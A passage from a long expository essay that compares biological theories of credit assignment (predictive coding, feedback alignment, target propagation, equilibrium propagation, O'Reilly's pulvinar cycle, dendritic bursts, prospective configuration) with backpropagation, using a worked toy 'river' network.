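ΔW_ij = learning rate × e_i × f(v_j)

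The change in the synapse depends only on the activity of the value unit that sends the signal and the error unit that receives it. A rule like this, which multiplies the activities on the two sides of a synapse, is called Hebbian. In the river example, with a learning rate of 0.5, w and a both drop to 0.5 and b stays at 1, as they did under backpropagation.

This rule must also use the sending unit's activity from the first pass. The hidden unit settled at 0, so if the update to a used that value, a would not change. A circuit that matches backpropagation in this way must therefore store each unit's activity from before it settled.

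Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, were the first to connect predictive coding and backpropagation. According to *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025), their approximation works when the input has more influence on the settled activity than the output does. The effect is nearly the same as holding the predictions fixed. If the sound and smell errors count for only a hundredth as much in the river network's energy, the hidden unit barely moves, from 1 to 0.990, and its error is −0.0098. Multiplying by 100 to undo the weighting gives −0.98, close to −1. No outside process has to hold the predictions fixed, but the teaching signal is now about 1% of the unit's normal activity, and a noisy neuron might not transmit so small a signal reliably.

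Whittington and Bogacz judged models by four requirements. Neurons should compute only from their inputs, synapses should change only according to the two neurons they join (and possibly a chemical signal), the network should need as little outside control as possible, and its wiring should be consistent with the neocortex. Predictive coding needs little outside control because the same rules apply whether or not a target is present. Without a target, the errors settle to zero and the network learns nothing. In a later review, they report that a predictive coding network misclassified about 1.7% of images on a standard test of handwritten digits, compared with 2–3% for a model that stores errors as changes in activity over time.

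### From layered networks to any differentiable program

Backpropagation is a special case of automatic differentiation, which finds the slopes of any program made of smooth steps. Such a program can be drawn as a computation graph, with a node for each quantity and arrows from each quantity to those that depend on it. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop Along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, gave every node an error unit and showed that the errors settle to the slopes that automatic differentiation would calculate. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* notes that this result also assumes the predictions are held fixed.

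"Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs" first tested the method on a single formula, tan(√(θv)) + sin(v²), where predictive coding converged quickly to the correct slope. The paper then compared predictive coding with backpropagation on several neural networks, using the same architecture for both and averaging over five random starts. Small image-recognition networks were trained on street photographs of house numbers and on two collections of tiny colour photographs, one with 10 categories and one with 100. A recurrent network, which has loops, was trained to guess the national origin of a name from its letters, and an LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network, was trained to predict the next character in the works of Shakespeare.

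The accuracy curves for predictive coding and backpropagation were practically indistinguishable. In the image network trained on the 10-category photographs, the gap between the settled errors and the true gradients stayed small and didn't grow during training. In the LSTM, with the number of settling steps fixed at 200, the gap grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text. The experiments were meant to show that the two methods agree, and the results are good evidence that they do. They are little evidence of how well predictive coding would do on hard problems, because both versions of each network were small and performed well below the best systems of the time.

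The experiments also used some features that no brain could have. The recurrent networks were still unrolled as in backpropagation through time, which makes implausible demands on memory. The image networks used the same weights at every position in the image, so each weight had to change according to activity all over the image. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge both problems but suggest a fix only for the second, which is to give each position its own weights.

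Settling takes many steps, so training the image networks took about 100 times as much computation as backpropagation, and training the LSTM took about 200 times as much. In the river example, at the paper's step size of 0.1, the hidden unit covers a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. Its error reaches 88% of its final value after 20 steps and is within a hundredth of a percent after 100. Deeper networks take longer to settle because errors have to pass through every layer in turn. In a chain where all the weights are 1, the fourth hidden unit back from the output has only 13% of its final error after 20 steps, and it takes about 100 steps to reach 99%.

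Millidge has since called the hundredfold figure an upper bound, needed only to match the gradients to several decimal places, and thinks careful tuning could reduce it to around tenfold. Much of the computation goes into simulating, on an ordinary computer, a process that a physical system could carry out by relaxing to equilibrium. *Predictive Coding Implemented as a Hardware Substrate Computes Gradients faster than Backpropagation* (2026) makes this case for purpose-built hardware. However, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* cites a proof that no variant that reproduces backpropagation can have lower time complexity than backpropagation itself.

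For an animal, the time settling takes matters more than the amount of computation. Millidge and colleagues concede that fifty trips back and forth through the brain would take too long when survival depends on a quick response. They reply that the world usually changes slowly, so the brain's activity may always be close to the point where it settles and need only a small adjustment. Millidge speculates that each settling step corresponds to one cycle of the brain's alpha or beta rhythms, which would allow roughly one to three weight updates per second. Pope's guess of two, which the evolution debate relies on, falls in that range.

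### What the equivalence requires

*On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (Rosenbaum, 2021) tested how much the match with backpropagation depends on holding the predictions fixed. Rosenbaum first let the predictions change, as in the original theory. A five-layer network learned to read handwritten digits about as well as one trained by backpropagation, but its weight changes didn't match the true gradients. Even with more than 100 settling steps, only the weight changes in the last two layers came close to them. On the 10-category photographs, with a network 141 times larger, the loss kept growing and training failed.

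With the predictions held fixed, the larger network learned about as well as it did under backpropagation, but it took 848 seconds instead of 58. Rosenbaum then proved that with a settling step size of 1 instead of 0.1, the errors exactly equal the backpropagated ones after as many steps as there are layers. In the river example, one step is enough because the hidden unit goes straight from 1 to 0.

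In the proof, the step is 1, so each layer's error changes only once, when the error from the layer after it arrives. Without the steps where nothing changes, the algorithm is the ordinary backward pass, or as Rosenbaum puts it, "backpropagation with extra steps". Any neural machinery that could run this version could therefore run backpropagation directly, so it's unclear why this version would be more biologically plausible. Rosenbaum adds that holding the predictions fixed is an extra assumption, which doesn't follow from the formal derivations of predictive coding as a kind of statistical inference.

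A defender can reply that we should expect this. If predictive coding is a way for neurons to carry out backpropagation, the two should compute the same thing, and the contribution is a circuit in which the errors have a physical location and each synapse has the information it needs to update. With small steps, all the layers can also adjust at once, without a coordinated backward sweep. I think this reply succeeds for the errors but not for the held predictions, because the circuit still needs some way to store them from the first pass.

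*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* describes another variant that gives exactly the same gradients as backpropagation. It lets the predictions move but changes the weights at precisely timed moments during settling. In the river example, the synapse for a would change at the start, when the sound error is −1, and the synapse for w would change one step later, when the hidden error reaches −1. One more step would spoil the match, because h is now 0 and the sound error has disappeared. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) similarly sums up the current position as being that predictive coding approximates backpropagation, or matches it exactly under suitable schedules.

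The table gives the errors each version would use to change the river network's weights. The errors in the row for weak outputs have been multiplied by 100.

| Version | Hidden error | Sound error | Smell error | What the circuit needs in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | −1 | −1 | 0 | A separate backward pass |
| Predictions held | −1 | −1 | 0 | A record of the first pass |
| Timed weight changes | −1 | −1 | 0 | A clock for each layer |
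| Weak outputs | −0.98 | −0.99 | 0.01 | Reliable signalling of tiny errors |
| Full settling | −0.33 | −0.67 | 0.33 | Nothing |

Only the last version is predictive coding with nothing added, and it differs most from backpropagation. Song and colleagues consider this difference an advantage.

A 2026 blog post, *What most people call Predictive Coding isn't actually Predictive Coding*, makes the related criticism that settling often stops too early. The theory requires activity to reach equilibrium, but papers that train large networks often allow only one or two steps per layer, just enough for a signal to cross the network. The post reports that a 20-layer network without response curves needed more than 10,000 steps, and suggests a rule of thumb of at least the cube of the number of layers. Stopping early also brings back an outside controller, because something has to halt every neuron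 at the same moment.

Predictive coding is most like backpropagation in the first moments of settling. *Predictive Coding* (2021), a review, notes that the first update step equals backpropagation even when the predictions aren't held fixed. So when a fast version of predictive coding performs about as well as backpropagation, that may be because it barely differs from backpropagation. The post proposes a mathematically equivalent form that uses backpropagation to carry the signals, which lets it reach the true equilibrium 100 to 1,000 times faster on a graphics processor. Its author accepts that this form isn't biologically plausible, but recommends it for finding out what the plausible form would learn.

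### Does the cortex do this?

These results show that a network of simple units, each using only local signals, could compute the gradients of backpropagation given the right additions. This answers the claim that no such circuit is possible, but it isn't evidence that the cortex contains one.

Evidence that the cortex uses predictive coding doesn't show that it approximates backpropagation. Endstopping, some visual illusions and the weaker response to repeated stimuli support the theory that the cortex predicts its input. But they concern activity, and the theory could be right about all of them even if synapses changed by a quite different rule. Predictive coding matches backpropagation only in the versions with held predictions, special timing or weak outputs, which that evidence doesn't address. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* similarly classes the version equivalent to backpropagation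 as local in its algorithm but implausible as a mechanism, because its designers chose the graph to mirror an artificial network rather than the anatomy of a brain.

The equivalence also changes what we should expect error neurons to respond to. Researchers often search for neurons that respond to surprise, but a backpropagated error measures how much a unit's activity affects the loss, and that effect can be large even when the input is unsurprising. Rosenbaum calculated the errors in a large image-recognition network that had correctly identified a triceratops. They were largest over the animal, the most predictable part of the picture given the label. A mismatch still had an effect, as the errors were much larger overall when he gave the network a picture of a carousel and the label "bald eagle". He tested only a handful of pictures and calls for more systematic tests.

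Millidge has cautioned that predictive coding has serious implausibilities of its own and shares the weight transport problem with backpropagation. The learning rule helps a little. A forward synapse and its backward counterpart join the same pair of units, and the rule multiplies the activities of those units, so both synapses change by the same amount and stay equal if they start equal. The rule doesn't explain how they would become equal, though random backward weights may be good enough, as Lillicrap and colleagues found for ordinary networks.

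The wiring between value and error units is a harder problem. Each value unit needs its own error unit, connected to no other value unit in its layer. Whittington and Bogacz say there is no evidence for such one-to-one connections in the neocortex, where connections are diffuse, and Millidge calls the requirement far too precise to be realistic. Millidge has worked on versions that relax both this requirement and the need for matching weights, but he described them as very preliminary and said it was unclear whether they would work in larger networks. He also considers making predictive coding work with spiking neurons an open problem.

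The extra units also slow the network down. A signal has to pass through an error unit on its way from one layer to the next, so in a network of L layers it crosses 2L − 1 synapses to produce a prediction, compared with L − 1 in other models. For ten layers, that is 19 instead of 9.

One way to avoid the wiring problem is to store each neuron's error inside the neuron itself. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, have a long branch called the apical dendrite that receives feedback from higher areas. Whittington and Bogacz show that rearranging the equations of predictive coding gives a network in which this branch holds the error, so no separate error neuron is needed. The rearranged network has the shorter path of L − 1 synapses, but it needs one-to-one connections elsewhere, from pyramidal cells in the next layer to the inhibitory cells that learn to imitate them.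 Ideally, those inhibitory cells would be trained before the rest of the network starts to learn.

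## The view that feedback connections carry approximate error signals in other ways

Predictive coding is one of several theories of how each neuron could get its own error signal. The others each remove some of the obstacles to backpropagation but leave some in place. The simplest of them drops the requirement that the backward weights match the forward ones.

### Random backward weights

Feedback alignment is the same as backpropagation, except that errors travel back through fixed random weights instead of copies of the forward weights. In the river example, backpropagation gave the hidden unit an error of a·(−1) + b·0 = −1. Feedback alignment replaces a and b in this formula with fixed random numbers p and q, but the forward pass still uses a and b.

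The hidden unit's teaching signal is now −p. If p is 0.6, the signal is −0.6 and w falls, as it should. If p is −0.6, w rises when it should fall. The changes to a and b don't involve the backward weights, so with a learning rate of 0.5, a drops to 0.5 either way. The loss falls from 0.5 to 0.11 when p is 0.6 and to 0.26 when p is −0.6. In the second case, it falls only because the change in a outweighs the wrong change in w.

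Lillicrap and colleagues give the general condition. Let e be the list of output errors, W the forward weights from the hidden units to the outputs, and B the backward weights. The teaching signal helps if eᵀWBe is positive on average, meaning the signal points within 90 degrees of backpropagation's. In the river network this quantity is p. In a large network, the signal from random backward weights starts at about 90 degrees from backpropagation's, so it would be nearly useless if the forward weights didn't adapt to the backward ones.

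To see how they adapt, suppose a young bear knows nothing about rivers, so w, a and b are all 0. This river has both sound and smell, so both targets are 1. Let p be −0.8 and q be 0.3. Both errors are 1, so the hidden unit's signal is −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5, and w becomes negative. The hidden unit's activity is then negative whenever the bear sees the river. The weights a and b change by error times hidden activity, so they become negative too. Each prediction is now the product of two negative numbers, which is positive. If the weights change in small steps, all three end at −1 and the network predicts both sound and smell perfectly.

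If this bear later stops hearing the river, backpropagation would send the hidden unit a·(−1) = 1, and the random weights would send nearly the same signal, p·(−1) = 0.8. If the smell disappears instead, backpropagation would send 1 and the random weights would send −0.3, which has the wrong sign. The network still learns that the smell has gone, because b rises to 0 while w drifts to −1.17 and a to −0.85. The alignment is only partial, but the output weights compensate for it.

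This network always aligns to some degree. When the learning steps are small, each one changes p·a + q·b by the hidden unit's activity times its teaching signal. The activity is w and the teaching signal is the rate at which w changes, so p·a + q·b grows exactly as fast as w²/2. If every weight starts at 0, p·a + q·b always equals w²/2 and is never negative. The forward and backward weights therefore can't end up more than 90 degrees apart, and here they finish 66 degrees apart. Lillicrap and colleagues describe the same process in larger networks, where information about B accumulates in the early weights and then passes into W.

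They first tested the method on a linear network with 30 inputs, 20 hidden units and 10 outputs. The angle between the two teaching signals started near 90 degrees and shrank quickly, though never to zero, and the network learned as fast as with backpropagation. A network trained with the method on handwritten digits misclassified 2.1% of new images, compared with 2.4% under backpropagation, even though they had tuned the settings for backpropagation. Deleting half of the connections in each direction, which left a 25% chance that any two neurons were connected both ways, raised the error rate only to 2.4%.

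Guerguiev, Kording and Richards (2019), in *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment*, report that random backward weights don't appear to work well in large networks. They propose a rule by which neurons use their own spikes to learn the correct backward weights, and it outperformed feedback alignment on four image datasets.

John Kolen and Jordan Pollack published a simpler rule for learning the backward weights in 1994. The forward synapse and its backward counterpart undergo the same change, and both also decay slightly. The shared change doesn't affect the gap between their strengths, so the decay steadily shrinks it. If the strengths start at 1 and −0.6 and both decay by 1% at each step, the gap of 1.6 shrinks to 0.59 after 100 steps and to 0.01 after 500. Predictive coding could use the same rule.

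The timing problem may be harder to solve. Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025), in *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?*, simulated networks in which signals take time to travel and learning never pauses. If an input lasts for a time T and its error arrives late by Δ, the useful change in the synapse is proportional to T − Δ, falling to zero when Δ reaches T. For a 50-millisecond input, an error that arrives 30 milliseconds late therefore produces 40% of the useful change it would produce with no delay. During the mismatch, the synapse learns by pairing activity from one input with the error from another.

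Learning was stable only when each synapse added up these coincidences over about two seconds, 40 times as long as each picture was shown. Deeper networks that passed errors back layer by layer tolerated less delay. The tasks were also tiny. One used digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, which a linear classifier already identifies with more than 89% accuracy.

Feedback alignment assumes a pathway that delivers a signed error to each learning neuron and changes its synapses without disturbing its activity. The cerebellum has something like this, because its climbing fibres fire all the time and can signal a negative error by slowing down. In the cortex, it would be evidence against the theory if lower areas learned just as well after experimenters silenced the feedback from higher ones. A more specific test is whether the feedback a neuron receives becomes a better guide to that neuron's effect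 on performance during training, as alignment requires.

### Errors as changes in activity

Lillicrap and colleagues thought it more likely that feedback in real circuits does change the activity of the neurons it reaches. Activity-difference learning uses that change as the neuron's error signal. Geoffrey Hinton presented a version at an unofficial workshop in 2007, according to Quanta Magazine.

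*Backpropagation and the brain* (Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, 2020) explains why the change in a hidden unit's activity can equal the backpropagated error. After the forward pass, each output moves slightly towards its target. In the river example, moving a tenth of the way changes the sound output from 1 to 0.9 and leaves the smell output at 1. Backward connections with strengths a and b pass these changes to the hidden unit, whose activity changes by a·(−0.1) + b·0 = −0.1. Dividing by the size of the move, a tenth, gives −1, the correct error. If the unit has a curved response, the change is automatically multiplied by the slope of the curve, as backpropagation requires. The same step repeats one layer further back, and each synapse changes by the activity of the sending neuron times the change in the receiving neuron's activity.

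The argument assumes that the backward weights equal the forward ones and that, without any nudge, the feedback would equal the hidden unit's existing activity. The river network fails the second condition because the feedback is a·1 + b·1 = 2, while the hidden unit's activity is 1. The unit would therefore change even if the bear had made no mistake. One fix is to use only the change the nudge makes to the feedback, from 2 to 1.9, which is again −0.1.

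Target propagation uses this idea with backward connections that learn to undo the forward ones. Each layer receives a target, the activity that would have produced better outputs, rather than an error, and adjusts its incoming weights to get closer to that target. In the river network, no hidden activity gives both sound 0 and smell 1, and the closest compromise is 0.5. The hidden unit's target is therefore 0.5 below its activity, whereas backpropagation gives it an error of −1. The gap is half as large because finding the compromise divides the error by a² + b² = 2, a measure of how strongly the unit affects the outputs.

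In larger networks such divisions can also change the direction of learning. They resemble a step of the Gauss-Newton method, which uses the curvature of the loss to take better steps than plain gradient descent. Bengio (2020), in *Deriving Differential Target Propagation from Iterating Approximate Inverses*, shows that a form of target propagation approximates such a step, and suggests that it might therefore optimise better than backpropagation as well as being more biologically plausible.

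Castiglione, Buckley and Simpson (2026) argue in *Trust Your Targets* that the proofs of this equivalence rest on unrealistic assumptions. These include infinitely small steps, training on one example at a time, and layers that can be inverted exactly, which is impossible for a layer with one hidden unit and two outputs. Their version drops these assumptions and matches standard optimisers on small images of digits and clothing, using about a tenth as many backward-pass equivalents as Adam. But it begins with a backward pass, so it doesn't help explain how a brain could do without one.

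Practical versions have also scaled badly. In 2018, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues reported in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* that variants of target propagation and feedback alignment did well at classifying handwritten digits but significantly worse than backpropagation on the harder task of classifying photographs. The gap was especially large when each unit had its own local connections, as neurons do, instead of sharing weights across the image. Newer variants may have narrowed the gap, but an algorithm that approximates backpropagation evidently won't always perform as well.

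Target propagation makes the distinctive anatomical prediction that feedback alone should be able to recreate a lower area's activity. If experimenters stimulated a higher area in its usual patterns and the lower area's response did not at all resemble the activity that normally accompanies those patterns, the backward connections would not be the learned inverses that the theory needs.

### Settling twice

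Equilibrium propagation gets its errors by comparing two settled states of the same network. Scellier and Bengio (2016), in *Equilibrium Propagation*, start with units connected in both directions at equal strength, whose activity changes until it reaches a minimum of an energy function. In the free phase, only the input is fixed and the network settles on a prediction. Then a weak force of strength β pulls the outputs towards their targets, and the disturbance spreads back through the hidden layers until the network settles again. If u_i and u_j are the activities of the two units that a connection joins, and each unit has a straight-line response, its weight changes by

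learning rate × (u_i·u_j when nudged − u_i·u_j when free) / β

Scellier and Bengio proved that as β shrinks towards zero, this follows the gradient of the prediction error exactly. The river network shows how quickly it converges. The connections a and b now run both ways, so the hidden unit gets back part of what it sends. Weights of 1 would make its activity grow without limit. With w = 1 and a = b = 0.5, the hidden unit settles at 2 and predicts sound 1 and smell 1, as before. The table gives the weight changes when the sound fails to arrive, before multiplying by the learning rate.

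| How strongly the targets act | Change in w | Change in a | Change in b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge with β = 0.1 | −0.83 | −3.30 | −1.56 |
| Nudge with β = 0.01 | −0.98 | −3.92 | −1.95 |
| Exact steepest descent | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| Targets replace the outputs (not divided by β) | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |

The weight b falls even though the smell prediction was right, because the smell unit also excites the hidden unit, which raises the predicted sound.

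Scellier and Bengio trained networks with up to three hidden layers to recognize handwritten digits. The networks misclassified none of the training images and 2–3% of new ones. The method needs no separate circuit for errors, since the neurons do the same thing in both phases. But it needs equal weights in the two directions, which brings back the weight transport problem unless something like Kolen and Pollack's rule solves it.

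The synapses also need to compare activity at two different times. Scellier and Bengio suggest that synapses respond continuously to how fast the receiving neuron's activity is changing, so they don't have to store the free state. This could connect the model to spike-timing-dependent plasticity, the experimental finding that a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed. *Backpropagation and the brain* makes the same connection, on the grounds that comparing a neuron's firing rate just before and just after an incoming spike would produce this pattern.

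In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) supports the broader theory but rejects this evidence. The classic timing results came from isolated pairs of spikes a second apart, and denser, more realistic activity gives a different pattern. He thinks the comparison spans whole periods of activity, not single spikes.

### O'Reilly's cycle of prediction and outcome

In 1996, Randall O'Reilly, a computational neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, derived a rule for learning from differences between two states of neural activity. His 2026 account adds a brain circuit that could produce the two states and enzymes that could compare them.

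The circuit involves the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, which sits beneath the cortex and exchanges signals with it. Many connections of ordinary strength from higher cortical areas together produce a prediction in the pulvinar's neurons. These neurons also receive a few exceptionally strong connections from cells in lower areas that burst every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise silent. A burst imposes the outcome on the pulvinar. The pulvinar neurons represent the prediction and then the outcome, and send both back to the cortex without calculating the difference. Two-way connections in the cortex then spread the change. A full cycle takes about 200 milliseconds, so there are about five a second, two and a half times Pope's conservative guess for the rate of updates in a brain.

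The two-way river network can show what the cortex would learn. During the prediction, its hidden unit is at 2. If the outcome fully replaces the prediction, the sound is 0, the smell is 1 and the hidden unit drops to 1.5. O'Reilly's rule subtracts the product of two neurons' activities in the prediction state from their product in the outcome state, which gives the last row of the table. The result is only 12 degrees from steepest descent, even though the change at the outputs is large. The circuit has difficulty with the missing sound because an absent sound doesn't cause a burst. Something else, such as inhibition from inputs that did arrive, would have to erase the predicted sound.

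O'Reilly proposes that two enzymes compete at the synapse, with CaMKII strengthening the connection and DAPK1 weakening it. Calcium entering the cell activates both through the same messenger molecule. If CaMKII's activity follows a fast running average of this signal and DAPK1's follows a slow one, the fast average mostly reflects the outcome, while the slow one still contains some of the prediction. The difference between the averages then indicates whether activity rose or fell between the prediction and the outcome.

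A simple calculation shows how much this depends on the speeds of the two averages. Suppose the fast average has a time constant of 20 milliseconds and the slow one 50 milliseconds, both start from zero, and the synapse responds to their difference at the end of the cycle.

| Activity in the two halves of the cycle | Fast average | Slow average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, then 50 | 49.8 | 46.2 | +3.7 |
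| 50, then 25 | 25.2 | 27.5 | −2.3 |
| 50 throughout | 50.0 | 49.1 | +0.9 |
| 25 throughout | 25.0 | 24.5 | +0.5 |

This is roughly the right behaviour, since rising activity strengthens the synapse, falling activity weakens it and steady activity does little. But if the slow average had a time constant of 200 milliseconds, the falling pattern would give +3.4 and strengthen the synapse. DAPK1 would have to be slow enough to retain the prediction but fast enough to register it. Measuring the two enzymes' speeds could therefore refute this part of the theory.

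O'Reilly says a theory of cortical learning must meet three criteria: computational, algorithmic and implementational. First, it must approximate a learning algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence, and he thinks only backpropagation qualifies. Second, it must run on known circuits of the cortex and connected structures. Third, it must explain in detail how the mechanisms work chemically. He claims that only his framework meets all three.

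Other theories meet the computational criterion as well as O'Reilly's does, because feedback alignment, predictive coding and target propagation also approximate backpropagation. Bartunov and colleagues' results show that an approximation doesn't necessarily have backpropagation's abilities. O'Reilly's group has built large spiking networks that learn a range of cognitive tasks. This is evidence that his rule works, but it is much weaker than the evidence large language models provide for backpropagation. An algorithm well suited to computer chips may also not be the best one for neurons. O'Reilly accepts that someone could find a more powerful algorithm, but considers it increasingly unlikely.

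His case is strongest on circuits. The pulvinar gives the theory a natural source of both predictions and outcomes, which equilibrium propagation does not specify, and no neurons have to specialise in errors. He argues that there is no significant evidence of the segregated channels that explicit error neurons would need. However, his main objection is to separate populations of error neurons, so it applies less to theories that keep the error inside a single neuron. His own circuit also relies on two-way connections of roughly matching strength to deliver the right error to each neuron.

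The theory is incomplete by his own implementational criterion, because he writes that the enzymes would do the job "if" one integrates faster than the other. In *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) report an experiment on slices of mouse hippocampus that supports the learning rule, but they also call the rule's molecular basis "yet to be determined."

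O'Reilly's theory is not the only one that starts from known biology. According to IAIFI, a physics and AI research institute, Liu Ziyin, Isaac Chuang and Tomaso Poggio have shown that gradient descent can be achieved through heterosynaptic plasticity, a well-documented process in which activity at one synapse alters others on the same neuron. The claim that only one framework qualifies is therefore too strong, although O'Reilly's is unusually specific about circuits and chemistry. O'Reilly calls for more experiments to decide between the possible mechanisms. If cortical areas learned to predict equally well without input from the pulvinar, his proposed circuit would be wrong, but a learning rule based on activity differences could still be right.

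### Dendrites and bursts

Activity-difference theories use the same spikes to represent the world and to carry teaching signals, so the two functions have to happen at different times. Dendritic models separate them in space instead. A pyramidal cell's apical dendrite is far from the synapses that bring in sensory signals, so feedback arriving there can influence learning without necessarily changing the cell's output.

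*Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* describes a simulation of such cells. Feedback causes plateau potentials, sustained rises in voltage, in the apical dendrite, and the difference between the plateaus before and after the target arrives determines how the cell's other synapses change. The researchers compared this local rule with backpropagation by measuring the angle between the weight changes each produced for the hidden layer. Unrelated changes to thousands of weights would be almost exactly 90 degrees apart, so a clearly smaller angle suggests that the two methods assign credit similarly. The network learned to classify images better than one without a hidden layer.

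Alexandre Payeur, Richard Naud and colleagues proposed in 2021 that neurons signal errors through bursts, rapid groups of spikes that occur more often when the apical dendrite is excited. In their model, the rate of events, each either a single spike or a burst, carries the ordinary signal, and the fraction of events that are bursts carries the teaching signal.

Suppose the river network's hidden neuron produces 10 events a second, and 20% of them are usually bursts. When the sound doesn't arrive, feedback excites the dendrite less and the burst fraction drops to 10%. The change in w is proportional to 10 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −1, whereas a rise to 30% would have given +1. The signal can have either sign because it is measured relative to the usual fraction. The event rate stays at 10, so the feedback doesn't disturb the prediction. Some synapses weaken quickly and respond mainly to the first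 spike of a burst, while others grow stronger during a burst, so different connections from the same axon can respond to the event rate or to the bursts. The backward weights still have to be learned or random, because bursts don't solve the weight transport problem.

Some experiments show that dendritic input can reverse the direction of learning. Lillicrap and colleagues cite work by Jesper Sjöström and others in which a procedure that normally strengthens synapses in the neocortex weakened them when it coincided with mild excitation of the dendrite. That excitation was too weak to cause spikes, so the result doesn't test the burst rule.

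Plateau potentials in the hippocampus also allow learning over a window of several seconds, about as long as Bacvanski and colleagues' simulations required. But O'Reilly interprets them as a fast, temporary form of learning in output neurons, which lets the brain quickly use what slower learning has already built. Under this interpretation, they don't assign credit across many layers. A similar process occurs in some pyramidal cells of the neocortex, but the signal that drives it there is still unclear.

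The burst theory requires the dendrite to be isolated enough that feedback can change the fraction of bursts without much changing the rate of events. If feedback changed both together, errors would be mixed with ordinary activity in the signal to the next area. An experimenter could test the theory's learning rule by keeping the number of events constant while varying how many are bursts. If the fraction of bursts had no effect on whether synapses strengthened or weakened, the rule would be wrong.

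## The view that the brain settles its activity before changing synapses

A predictive coding network departs from backpropagation when its activity settles fully before its synapses change, and Song and colleagues argue that this departure is an advantage. In their view, the brain's activity first settles in response to the outcome and its synapses change only afterward, which makes the brain learn faster and forget less. They call this principle prospective configuration.

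Backpropagation changes the weights first, and the neurons' activity changes the next time the input arrives. In prospective configuration, the outcome first moves the neurons towards the activity that would have predicted it, and the synapses then change so that the network comes closer to producing that activity by itself. This can happen in any network that settles by minimizing an energy function, though Song and colleagues mostly simulate predictive coding.

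### The river after full settling

In the river network, the outcome fixes the sound at 0 and the smell at 1, so only the hidden unit's activity h can move. With all the weights at 1, the energy is

E = ½[(h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²]

Its slope is 3h − 2, so h settles at 2/3. The hidden unit's error is then −1/3, the sound error is −2/3 and the smell error is +1/3.

Backpropagation has no smell error. Here, once h has dropped to 2/3, the network predicts too little smell, and this error strengthens b. With a learning rate of 0.5, each weight changes by half the product of the error and the sending unit's activity:

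w = 1 − ½ · ⅓ · 1 = 5/6

a = 1 − ½ · ⅔ · ⅔ = 7/9

b = 1 + ½ · ⅓ · ⅔ = 10/9

On the next visit, the bear predicts a sound of 35/54, about 0.65, and a smell of 50/54, about 0.93. Backpropagation at the same learning rate changes the sound prediction much more, so the table also includes a smaller backpropagation step that makes the same progress on the sound.

| After one visit | Sound | Smell | Loss |
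|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backpropagation, learning rate 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Backpropagation, learning rate 0.195 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| Settling first, learning rate 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.21 |

For the same progress in unlearning the sound, the bear loses 7% of its smell prediction with settling and 19% with backpropagation. The gap persists over repeated visits: at a learning rate of 0.2, which Song and colleagues used for this network, the smell prediction falls no lower than 0.93 with settling and 0.76 with backpropagation. The bear unlearns the sound more slowly with settling, and after six visits its sound prediction is 0.42, compared with 0.33 under backpropagation.

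Less settling works better in this example. If h didn't move at all, the only error would be at the sound unit and only a would change, which is the ideal repair. After a single settling step of size 0.1, h is 0.9, and a small weight update changes the smell about 1% as much as the sound, compared with 14% after full settling and 50% under backpropagation. Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, found the same pattern in an almost identical network. They explain that with little settling the shared weight hardly changes, so nearly all the learning happens in the last layer. Learning mostly in the last layer suits a bear whose hidden unit is already useful, but a network that has to build new features must change its earlier weights too.

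### Where the advantage comes from

Song and colleagues use another small network to show why settling can assign credit better. An input of 1 feeds two hidden units through weights of 0. Each hidden unit drives its own output, the first with a weight of 1 and the second with a weight of 2. Both outputs have a target of 1, so if only the incoming weights can change, they need to reach 1 and 0.5.

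Backpropagation multiplies each output error by the outgoing weight, which gives hidden errors of 1 and 2, so the incoming weight that needs the smaller change gets the larger one. With settling, the hidden units move to 0.5 and 0.4, which are also their errors, so the weight that needs the larger change now gets it. The errors in backpropagation depend on how sensitive the loss is to each unit, whereas the errors after settling also depend on how little a strongly connected unit has to move.

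Oliviers and colleagues worked out the general case for layered networks without response curves. Let r be the list of output errors before settling. After settling, the output errors are S⁻¹r, where

S = I + the sum of WWᵀ over all hidden layers

Here I is the identity matrix and W is the combined effect of all the weights between a hidden layer and the output. In the river network, S has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The off-diagonal entries are 1 because the hidden unit drives both outputs. Applying S⁻¹ to r = (−1, 0) gives (−2/3, 1/3), the errors found above.

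For a small learning rate, backpropagation changes the sound and smell predictions in the proportions (−2, −1), and settling changes them in the proportions (−7/9, −1/9). If a and b learned 1.5 times as fast as w, settling would give (−1, 0), leaving the smell prediction unchanged. Oliviers and colleagues prove that a suitable learning rate for each layer always achieves this when a linear network learns from one example, but they regard the adjustment as biologically implausible and treat it as a benchmark.

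They and Song's group measure interference by target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the error and the change in the network's output. A value of 1 means no interference. In the river network, target alignment for small steps is 0.89 under backpropagation and 0.99 with settling. In larger random networks without response curves, it fell with depth under backpropagation and stayed much higher with settling.

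The size of the advantage depends on the weights. Oliviers and colleagues found it largest in networks that were deep, narrow or already trained. But with a common software default for the starting weights, alignment worsened markedly with depth even when the network settled. Song and colleagues report that both rules reach perfect alignment when the weight matrices start orthogonal, meaning that they rotate signals without stretching them. In networks with layers of equal width, S is then a multiple of the identity matrix, so settling has no overlap to remove.

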